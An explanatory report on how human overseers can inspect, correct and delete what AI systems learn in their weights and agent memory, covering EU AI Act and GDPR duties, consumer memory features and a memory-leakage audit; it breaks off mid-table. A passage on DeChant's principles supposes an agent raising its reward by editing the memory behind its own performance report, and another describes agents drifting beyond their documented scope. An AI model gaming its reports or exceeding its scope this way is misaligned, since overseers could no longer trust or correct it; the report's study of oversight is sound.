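# How human overseers can inspect, correct and remove what an AI system has learned

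## What does an AI system learn, where is it kept, and who oversees it?

An AI system that learns relies heavily on material that nobody entered by hand. Some of this material is in the system's model, a very large set of numbers that training adjusted until the model performed well. Agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, may also store material in notes and records that they write during use and read back later. In human oversight, a person monitors the system in use and can intervene. The EU AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, which include AI for credit, hiring, benefits and medical devices. An overseer who wants to know why a system treats a case as it does will eventually have to ask what the system has learned and from where. How hard that is to answer depends largely on whether the material is in the model or in the notes.

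### The weights

Most current AI models are neural networks: layers of simple processing units, called neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Every connection between two neurons has a strength, its weight. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

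The weights start out more or less random. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the training algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes. For a language model, a mistake means giving too little probability to the word that actually came next in some piece of text. Call the size of the mistake $L$. The algorithm works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would make $L$ larger or smaller, and then moves the weight a small step (of a size set by $\eta$) in the direction that helps:

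$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Training adjusts a model's weights over billions or trillions of examples, and no step in the procedure assigns a fact to a particular place. A sentence about Paris changes a great many weights by a tiny amount, and the next sentence, about tax law or football, changes many of the same weights again. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

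Developers usually train a model in stages, first pre-training it on a huge and varied collection of text and then fine-tuning it on smaller, chosen material. A cheaper form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of add-on weights (LoRA adapters are a common type), which the developer can attach or detach. After training, the weights normally stay the same whatever the model processes, unless somebody trains it further or replaces it with a new version. Researchers have built systems that update add-on weights during use, but these are the exception.

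An overseer can't look up the weight that holds a given fact, partly because the network is so tangled. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do many distinct jobs. Barez and colleagues call this polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, and interfering with the neuron changes the model's behaviour on all of them.

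The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. A toy case with two neurons and three concepts shows how. Draw the concepts as three arrows from one point, 120 degrees apart:

- "forged" is the pair of activations (1, 0)
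- "payslip" is (−0.5, 0.87)
- "employer" is (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the current activations by that concept's pair, adds the two products, and ignores negative results. When only "forged" is active, its test gives 1 and the other tests give 0, so two neurons can keep three concepts apart. When "forged" and "payslip" are both active, each reads at half strength, and when all three concepts are active, they cancel out completely. The method therefore depends on few concepts being active at a time, which seems to be roughly the case when a large model handles any one piece of text. Real layers have thousands of neurons and far more room for nearly separate directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on what such findings imply about understanding, states that a single neuron may take part in dozens or hundreds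 of features.

In the toy case, a crude repair such as switching off the first neuron removes "forged" but also lowers the readings for "payslip" and "employer" by a quarter. Changing the weights on either side of that neuron also affects all three concepts, because they share those weights.

Superposition is widely used but still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list it as one. Even if no single number holds a fact, researchers can sometimes trace a model's recall of it to particular components, though they can't be sure they have found every route by which the model reaches it.

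### The notes an agent keeps

A language model on its own retains nothing from one call to the next. Apart from what training stored in its weights, any information it uses must be in the prompt. The prompt has to fit in the context window, which is limited in size and starts empty in a new session unless software fills it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, distinguishes three things that people call memory in a language model: what the weights hold, what the context window temporarily holds, and explicit external memory, which is kept in storage outside the weights.

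External memory matters most for agents, which often use it to record what they learn while working. An agent combines a model with software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser or a database, and work towards a goal with less help from people. Qingyao Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, argues that external memory is currently the most practical way for an agent to keep learning after release, because retraining the model for every user, task and correction is rarely feasible.

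Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, distinguish two sorts of item in such a memory. Source records are what the agent received: a user's message, a piece of a document, the result of a tool. Derived memories are what the agent wrote from other items, such as a summary, an extracted fact or an entry in a profile. The usual loop runs like this:

1. New material arrives.
2. The software searches the memory for related items and puts them in the prompt next to the new material.
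3. The model writes derived memories from everything in that prompt: new facts, changes to old ones, a summary of the session.
4. The software stores each derived memory with a text embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A later search for "fake wage slip" can then find a note about forged payslips.
5. When the next task comes in, the search brings some of these memories back into a new prompt.

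Step 5 repeats step 2, so the agent soon writes memories based on earlier memories. Ameur and colleagues describe the result as a graph in which every derived memory points back to its parents, the items it came from. The record of those links is the memory's lineage. The software has to create this record by noting the parents when it writes each derived memory.

Memory designs differ in what they store. According to *RecMem* (2026), a paper proposing one such design, most systems turn conversations into summaries, single facts or the linked nodes of a graph. Some also save skills, which are procedures or pieces of code that worked once and that the agent can run again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, treats a stored fact as evidence for the model to weigh, a stored preference as closer to a standing instruction, and a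 stored skill as something the agent can execute. This distinction matters to overseers because an error in a preference or skill can affect the agent's actions more directly than an error in a fact.

### An invented example: the benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office uses an agent to prepare decisions on claims. During one week in March, the agent reads three case files in which a caseworker has marked a payslip from employer X as forged. From these source records, it writes itself the lesson "payslips from employer X are often forged". On Friday it repeats the lesson in its summary of the week. At the end of the month it uses the weekly summary to update its profile of employer X, which then contains the suspicion too.

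In May a woman who works for employer X claims housing support. The software searches the memory for her employer's name, finds the profile and adds it to the prompt. The agent recommends holding her claim until someone has checked her payslips.

Nobody at the office wrote or approved that lesson. It may be true, but the word "often" leaves out how many payslips from employer X the agent has seen. Three forgeries among four payslips would be much stronger evidence than three among four hundred. Qingyao Ai calls this kind of step "lifting": several recorded episodes become one reusable rule. Ai considers it an open question when such abstraction helps and when it hurts. General rules and preferences often fail by being applied beyond the people or situations they came from. The woman with the housing claim, for example, had nothing to do with the three files.

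### Four things an overseer may want to do

A supervisor who hears about the held claim may want to *inspect* what the agent has stored about employer X, *correct* it (to "three forged payslips in March, out of 400 checked"), or *remove* it. A fourth task, which is easier to forget, is to *monitor influence*, which is the difference a stored item makes to behaviour compared with the same system without that item. The agent might have held the claim anyway for some unrelated reason, in which case deleting the lesson would change nothing for the claimant.

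If the firm behind the agent fine-tunes the model on a year of the office's case notes, the same suspicion may end up in the weights, which have no entry on employer X for an overseer to open. Ding and colleagues make the general point that a written lesson and a change in weights can carry the same know-how, but only the written lesson can be deleted, attributed and rolled back. This is slightly overstated, since researchers are working on methods for changing weights after they have been trained, but it seems right about what overseers can do without special methods. The table sets out what each task involves for written lessons and for weights.

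| Task | Weights | External memory |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Question the model, or analyse its internal activity; there are no entries to read | Open the store and read the records |
| Correct | Knowledge editing: change the weights directly so that the model gives a different answer on a chosen fact | Rewrite the record, and any derived memory that repeats it |
| Remove | Unlearning: change the model so that it behaves as if the chosen data had never been in its training | Delete the record, its derived memories and any remaining copies |
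| Monitor influence | Compare the model with one trained without the data, or estimate the difference | Run the same case with and without the item (an ablation) |

A single source record in the right-hand column can be easy to remove, but memories derived from it remain. Deleting the three case files, for example, leaves the lesson, the summary and the profile in place. Add-on weights fall somewhere between the columns. A developer can detach them in one step, but this also removes everything else the model learned through them.

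### Who can reach what

The people who might inspect, correct or remove what an AI system has learned work for different organisations. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes two role names from the EU AI Act. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. In the example, a software firm is the provider, the benefits office is the deployer, and the caseworker who gives the agent its tasks is the user. There may also be an auditor or a regulator outside both organisations.

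Auditing research sorts access into three levels. White-box access covers the inside of the model and how its developer trained it. Black-box access means sending inputs and looking at outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include documentation and some testing under controlled conditions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that a company's internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and independent researchers and users have black-box access. In practice, outside auditors can have less access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the leading AI companies, describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Vadlamani and colleagues add that no single party sees everything, because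 internal teams can look deepest into the technology, while users and outside researchers often come across behaviour that never appeared in testing.

These levels mainly describe access to the model, and access to external memory may not match them. If the benefits office hosts the agent's memory, its administrators can open every record, even if they have no access to the weights. The software firm may also lack access to the weights, since many firms build products on a model that they reach only through another company's online interface. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, the office can hold the weights on its own machines, but it would still have to interpret them. The caseworker sees the agent's answers and, in some products, a page that lists its memories. The claimant does not use the system and may see only the decision letter.

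An overseer's influence also depends on when they step in. Baum and Laux distinguish a person "in the loop", whose contribution every decision needs, from a person "on the loop", who can only correct a process that otherwise runs by itself. A caseworker who must sign each decision is in the loop, while a supervisor who can stop or change decisions but doesn't have to approve them is on the loop. The supervisor might intervene live, afterwards by reviewing logs once a week, or in advance, for example by forbidding the agent to store general lessons about employers. The same person can hold more than one of these roles.

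Supervisors will often review an agent's memory weekly, and a periodic review changes later decisions but not earlier ones. If the supervisor finds the lesson about employer X in June and deletes every copy, the claim from May stays on hold until someone reopens the file.

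## What does the law require of those who oversee a high-risk system?

Two European laws are relevant to what the supervisor at the benefits office can do about the stored lesson on employer X. The EU AI Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system must involve. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about themselves, including the right to have it corrected or erased. Neither fits the lesson very well, because the AI Act's article on oversight is mainly about a system's outputs and the GDPR covers stored material only if it is personal data.

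### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026 sets out the duty of human oversight in five paragraphs, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 14* page.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The design must include suitable "human-machine interface tools", so the requirement covers the overseer's screen. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse.

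Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the benefits agent, a page that lists its memories would be a built-in measure, and a rule that a caseworker must sign every hold would be one for the office to carry out.

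Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it in order to detect and address anomalies | Notice that the agent holds an unusual number of claims from employer X's staff |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | Avoid assuming that a hold is justified because the agent recommended it |
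| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available | Find out that the recommendation drew on the profile of employer X |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Release the woman's housing claim |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop | Switch the agent off |

Point (b) covers only awareness of the bias, and whether awareness makes people check more carefully is a question for experiments.

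Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. This exception is wide because police and border agencies are probably among the main users of such systems.

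Article 14 mostly binds the provider, who must supply a system that people can oversee. The deployer's duties are in Article 26, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. As the deployer, the benefits office must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A 2026 amendment weakened the Act's general duty to train staff in AI but did not change the stricter wording about overseers.

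### Does effective oversight include changing what a system has learned?

The two strongest powers in Article 14(4) are to override a single output and to stop the whole system. If the supervisor releases the woman's claim, the lesson stays in memory and the agent will probably recommend holding the next claim from the same employer. If the supervisor switches the agent off, the office loses everything else the agent does. The article does not mention reading, editing or erasing what the system has stored.

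Other parts of the Act do require deletion, which is a reason not to read that requirement into Article 14. Under Article 4a, a provider that processes sensitive personal data to detect bias must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Under Article 26(10), if a judge or authority refuses permission for a search with retrospective biometric identification, the deployer must delete the personal data linked to that search. Article 20 makes the provider responsible for repair, requiring it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaches the Act. So an overseer who can't edit the memory can still report the problem and wait for the provider to act.

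There are also reasons for a wider reading. Point (a) covers "detecting and addressing" anomalies, and reversing the same mistake claim by claim does not seem to address its cause. Oversight must also be proportionate to autonomy, and an agent that writes its own working rules has more autonomy than one that only follows rules written by others.

Article 14 seems to support an overseer's right to see the stored material behind an output, at least when it is in external memory, and to have a workable way to get errors fixed. It probably doesn't guarantee that the overseer can edit that material directly. The case is weaker still for material stored in the model's weights, because the built-in measures depend on technical feasibility and point (c) depends on the tools available.

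*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) draws on a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that overseers may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A supervisor who can reverse holds but has no access to the learned lesson behind them would be in roughly this position.

A technical standard may eventually settle some of this. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight is prEN 18229-1. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described it as a confidential working draft that had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish the AI Act standards in the last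 quarter of 2026, and in July EU legislators still cited delays to the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, also gives guidance on human oversight, but Nannini and colleagues write that it assumes a bounded system presenting separate outputs to a reviewer, which is a poor match for agents working in groups.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

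The Act deals with learning more directly in the articles on accuracy, records and changes to a system. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs ("feedback loops"). The lesson about employer X can start such a loop because it is an output that becomes an input in later prompts.

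The Act does not define "continues to learn", so it is less clear whether the phrase covers an agent whose weights stay fixed while only its notes change. Nannini and colleagues argue that a related phrase in the Act's definition of an AI system, "adaptiveness after deployment", includes the build-up of memory. It would be odd to exclude memory from Article 15(4), since the harm is the same whether biased output comes back through a note or a change in weights.

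Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, lists attacks on training data and on pre-trained components, but not false notes that an attacker plants in an agent's memory. Its general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities should still cover such notes. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 and conclude that it requires resilience against disruptions to performance.

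The supervisor needs records to trace a loop. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and major changes. It does not specify whether writing a memory is such an event, so a provider might log every recommendation but not the source records behind each lesson. The provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If the office keeps its logs for only six months, the March entries that explain the lesson could be gone by October while the lesson is still in use. Keeping the logs longer can conflict with a duty to erase personal data.

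The Act also requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The provider carries out the first assessment before release to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

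Learning systems would often cross this threshold if every change counted, so Article 43(4) makes an exception for them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page, changes that the provider fixed in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The instructions for use must also list these changes so the deployer can look them up.

It is uncertain how precise the provider has to be. "The agent will store lessons from case files" specifies a mechanism but not what the agent will learn or how its recommendations will shift. Since the exception is for changes to the system "and its performance", a careful provider would also set limits on the results, such as how far the share of held claims may move before someone investigates. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits, the provider assesses its own system, and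 no outside body has to approve those limits.

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a deployer, takes on the duties of its provider. Correcting one false entry would hardly count as a substantial modification, but fine-tuning the model on a year of the office's case notes might. When a firm builds on another company's model, the article also requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the firm needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The written agreement may be the most useful tool in the Act for a firm that can't access the model's weights itself.

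### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and public benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment did not reword Articles 3(23), 12, 14, 15, 26 or 43(4). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and writes that the EU has only gained time.

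The change may be larger for regulated products, though. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, and in those areas it may limit the Act's requirements, including those on oversight. Some of the duties of a person overseeing an AI medical device could then come from medical device law.

If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agent released in 2027 could therefore run for about three years without a legal duty under Article 14. An agent can learn a great deal while its design stays the same, so on a literal reading, even a large change in what it has stored would not make the duties apply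 sooner.

### When does drift make a system unlawful?

Nannini and colleagues apply the rules on modification to agents, and distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after release:

- **Anticipated adaptation.** The agent chooses tools from a documented list, retrieves documents, or adapts to what it reads within a session. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.
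- **Continuous learning.** The agent's weights change as it trains on data from use. This may be a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new ways to use its tools, takes on tasks outside its documented scope, or builds up a memory across sessions that gradually changes how it behaves. The paper treats this as the hardest case.

The lesson about employer X belongs mostly under emergent drift. Although notes are much easier to read than weights, the change is legally difficult because nobody decides on it or releases it on a particular day. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, treats updated software as a new product if three conditions hold: the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk,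 and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits separate software updates, not a system that changes a little every day.

They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They argue that a provider that can't detect when an agent's behaviour has left the assessed range can't show that the system meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after release. To fix this, they propose that the provider save dated versions of the agent's memory, tools and policies, and compare the agent's behaviour with the range that the first assessment covered.

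This is the paper's interpretation, and parts of it go beyond the statute. One passage attributes to Article 14(4) a rule that oversight must match the system's "autonomy and adaptiveness". The rule is in Article 14(3), and it covers risks, autonomy and context of use but not adaptiveness (the paper quotes it correctly elsewhere). The paper also derives from Article 14 a duty to document whether the system keeps learning and how oversight affects that learning. Article 14 contains no such duty, though Articles 13 and 43 require a record of changes determined in advance. The paper describes the double check for biometric identification as absolute, but the requirement has exceptions for police, migration and asylum.

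The larger problem is that the paper treats the requirements as "currently" binding, but for new systems they will begin to apply in December 2027 at the earliest. After that the argument has some force, because a provider must be able to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Even then, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, so an authority could reasonably tolerate some variation that nobody can trace. The claim is most convincing for an agent whose provider keeps no earlier versions of its memory, because it might be impossible to tell whether the hold in May came from the system the provider assessed or from something the agent wrote in March.

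### Correction and erasure under the GDPR

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a person's rights to correction and erasure don't depend on the dates above. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected, and incomplete data completed, without undue delay. Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. Exceptions apply, including for legal obligations and tasks in the public interest, so a benefits office can sometimes refuse.

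People exercise these rights against the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority confirmed in its February 2026 guidance on agents that an agent's autonomy does not displace legal responsibility. The office can't excuse a false note by saying that the agent wrote it. It also shouldn't wait for a complaint, because Article 5 requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data.

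The GDPR protects natural persons, but "payslips from employer X are often forged" is a statement about a company. The woman with the housing claim can therefore challenge a note that her own payslip is suspect, but perhaps not the general lesson behind it. She might argue that the lesson relates to her once the agent uses it against her. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. It is uncertain whether this test covers a rule about someone's employer.

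A more basic dispute is whether a model's weights contain personal data at all. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relations between them. On this view, people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The main objection is that models sometimes reproduce names, contact details or whole passages from their training data, which would be hard to explain if the weights contained no such data.

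The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is no significant risk that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. Authorities must decide case by case, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The opinion also accepts that an authority may in some cases order the erasure of a whole model if its developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. Under the UK regulator's broadly similar guidance on AI and data protection, a request to erase training data does not normally extend to models trained on that data, unless the models contain it or someone could use them to infer it.

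Courts have considered a related question in copyright law, which is whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that the weights of a model that could reproduce song lyrics contained copies of them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. Both were first-instance rulings, and neither court decided what counts as personal data.

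Much of the disagreement is about what "contain" means. Weights contain almost nothing if the word means holding a readable entry. If it means that somebody could extract the information with reasonable effort, the answer depends on the model and on the best extraction methods known at the time, so a model that counts as anonymous today may not later. The Board's test uses the second meaning, which seems more sensible because the harm to a person comes from the information getting out. Even where a person does have a right to erasure from the weights, whether unlearning can satisfy that right is a separate technical question.

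### Two American approaches

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained or used data. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC reached similar settlements with WW International in 2022, over children's data, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in shops.

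These orders depend on how a company made a model, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that the weights still contain anyone's data. In that respect they resemble deletion by lineage, applied to a whole model. The company also loses whatever the model learned lawfully. The orders follow an FTC investigation, so they are of little use to an overseer who wants to fix one mistake.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead reviews some changes before they happen. Under a law Congress passed in 2022, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application.

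Article 43(4) of the AI Act works on a similar principle, but the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a benefits agent in Europe would assess its own plan. The American approach suits scheduled retraining, where the manufacturer can test each new version against set criteria before patients encounter it. It would be much harder to apply to an agent that records a lesson and uses it on the next claim.

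## Can an overseer see and correct what an agent has stored in its memory?

An overseer can often read an agent's external memory, but how the developer built that memory determines whether the displayed text is complete and whether corrections last. Most of the public evidence comes from consumer assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because anyone with an account can view their memory pages.

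### Four principles for an agent's memory

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposed four principles before lasting memory was common in agents. They concern episodic memory, which is memory of particular events that the agent took part in:

1. People can interpret the memories.
2. Users can add and delete them.
3. Users can isolate the memories and detach them from the rest of the system.
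4. The agent can't edit them.

People can't watch everything an agent does over weeks of work, so to monitor it they will need records they can interpret. Plain text, images and video would be easiest to check, but DeChant expects raw recordings to be too large to store and search, so developers will probably compress them. A compressed memory can still count as interpretable if it yields accurate summaries and reliable answers to an overseer's questions, but the overseer then relies on software to produce them instead of reading the records directly.

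Privacy is one reason to let users add and delete an agent's memories, and control is another. An agent may build new plans from past episodes, so changing the episodes it stores changes what it does later. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Later, when it needs sugar for baking, it tries to do the same, without understanding that the owner had asked for permission. Deleting the episode might prevent this, and so might adding one that marks the act as wrong. Deletion should work better for an agent's own history than for general knowledge, which the agent could find again on the internet.

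Users can delete a memory completely only if it is separate from everything else, so DeChant wants memories stored in a detachable format. This principle may reduce an agent's capability more than any of the others. Human episodic memories seem to be spread over many areas of the brain, and people draw on them to plan, imagine and solve problems. An agent with its memories in a separate store may not be able to use them as flexibly. DeChant hopes that somebody will invent designs that avoid this loss, and leaves open how large the trade-off between safety and usefulness is.

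Banning the agent from editing its memory protects the accuracy of the record. If an agent's reward depends on a performance report that it writes from memory, it could score higher by changing the memory than by doing better work. DeChant admits some tension between this ban and user editing, since the software must accept changes from a person and refuse the same changes from the agent. The ban also prevents the agent from updating what it has stored, so the benefits agent breaks the rule every time it revises its profile of employer X. A milder version would lock the source records and let the agent revise only its derived memories.

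### What current products show and leave out

OpenAI has moved ChatGPT's memory from a list of entries to a summary. The original saved memories, introduced in April 2024, were separate notes that ChatGPT wrote during a chat, usually in response to a strong cue such as "remember". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, these notes tended to become outdated. For example, an entry about a trip to Singapore in July is wrong by August. Notes could also conflict, as in OpenAI's example, quoted by the technology site Thurrott, of an account that contained both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

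In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing the list with a more capable version of a background process it calls dreaming. Dreaming draws on many past chats and rewrites the stored material over time, which is roughly the opposite of DeChant's fourth principle. Users now review a summary of the result. They can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or select "Don't mention this again".

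OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the summary may omit details that seem less relevant or unsuitable, or that come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A list of the past chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer may appear below it, but this list can also be incomplete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to the information but leaves its source in place. For an overseer, that option could be worse than doing nothing, because a benefits agent with a similar control might stop citing the suspicion about employer X but still hold claims on that basis.

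The new design seems to work better as a memory. According to the website Glasp, success on OpenAI's own test of factual recall rose from 41.5% with the saved memories of 2024 to 82.8% with the 2026 system. The new system also draws on far more material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving up a readable list. A developer could in principle run the same background process and show users everything it writes.

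Some users would have preferred to keep the list of saved memories. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* calls the new record harder to audit. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user describes having used the old entries as settings, or "a lightweight configuration layer", and calls the change disruptive. Users can still switch back to the list where OpenAI offers that option.

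Anthropic's older memory system for Claude combined a user's chats into a single summary every 24 hours. The newer system, which had replaced it for most users by August 2026, stores short files, each on one topic. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can read, edit or delete every file. Claude adds to the files during chats without being asked. By default it doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religious beliefs, and it never saves some others, such as criminal history.

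The list of topics does not include the past chats themselves, which Claude can search separately on paid plans. Someone who deletes a topic but keeps the chat may therefore see the information come back. Deleting only the chat doesn't remove the information either, because under the new system memory entries from a deleted chat stay in place, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The older synthesis did change when a user deleted a chat, so the new memory is less closely tied to its sources, although it is easier to read.

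Anthropic's controls for organisations are also poorly suited to oversight. The owner of a company account can turn memory off for everyone, which deletes all of it, but can't view or edit an individual member's memories in the product. Administrators can export the entries, but the system doesn't log members' edits. These limits partly protect employees' privacy, but a supervisor at the benefits office would need shared entries they could correct and a log of who changed them.

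Google introduced its Memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. Before that, users could find, edit and delete individual pieces of saved information in the settings, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts personal details into categories such as work, relationships and interests. Users can edit or remove the details and view a history of changes, which could help an overseer see when a wrong entry appeared. The feature is officially for adult subscribers in the US, though Keverenge also found it working in a browser on a free account outside the US.

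It is less clear how complete the page is. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, writes that users can check exactly what Gemini knows about them in one window. Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, calls the page a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from conversations, which is probably more accurate. Gemini can also use connected Google apps and custom instructions, which such a snapshot may not cover. Google promises only that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain the connected information it used, and suggests that users ask if it doesn't.

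The benefits office probably couldn't use some of these features. Anthropic does not offer memory to organisations with public-sector agreements, and OpenAI turns its newer memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. A firm that builds a benefits agent would have to design the memory and its screens itself, and could follow DeChant's principles when it does.

### An audit of five commercial agents

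To check whether a memory page is complete, an auditor has to know what the agent could have learned. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, solved this by inventing the users. They created two personas and gave each of them 83 attributes in 11 categories, from passport numbers and income to illnesses, hobbies and family conflicts. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 chat sessions on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika. The main test went like this:

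1. The persona mentioned its attributes during everyday tasks, such as drafting an email, and never asked the agent to remember anything.
2. The researchers deleted the chat history but kept the agent's persistent memory, the store meant to outlast individual chats.
3. They read the visible memory page, asked what the agent remembered in general, and then asked about each attribute separately.
4. They deleted the persistent memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again.

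A language model, GPT-4.1, compared the answers with the personas' true details. It was right on 99% of a sample of 500 answers that two people had labelled.

On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more of the attributes than the visible page did. The table covers accounts where the agent was never asked to remember anything, except in the last column, which averages all the tests after deletion.

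| Agent | Attributes on the visible page | Extra attributes from specific questions | Specific questions that still leaked after complete deletion | Average leakage after deletion, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3 points | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | none | 30.1 points | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | none | 34.9 points | 23.8% | 10.4% |
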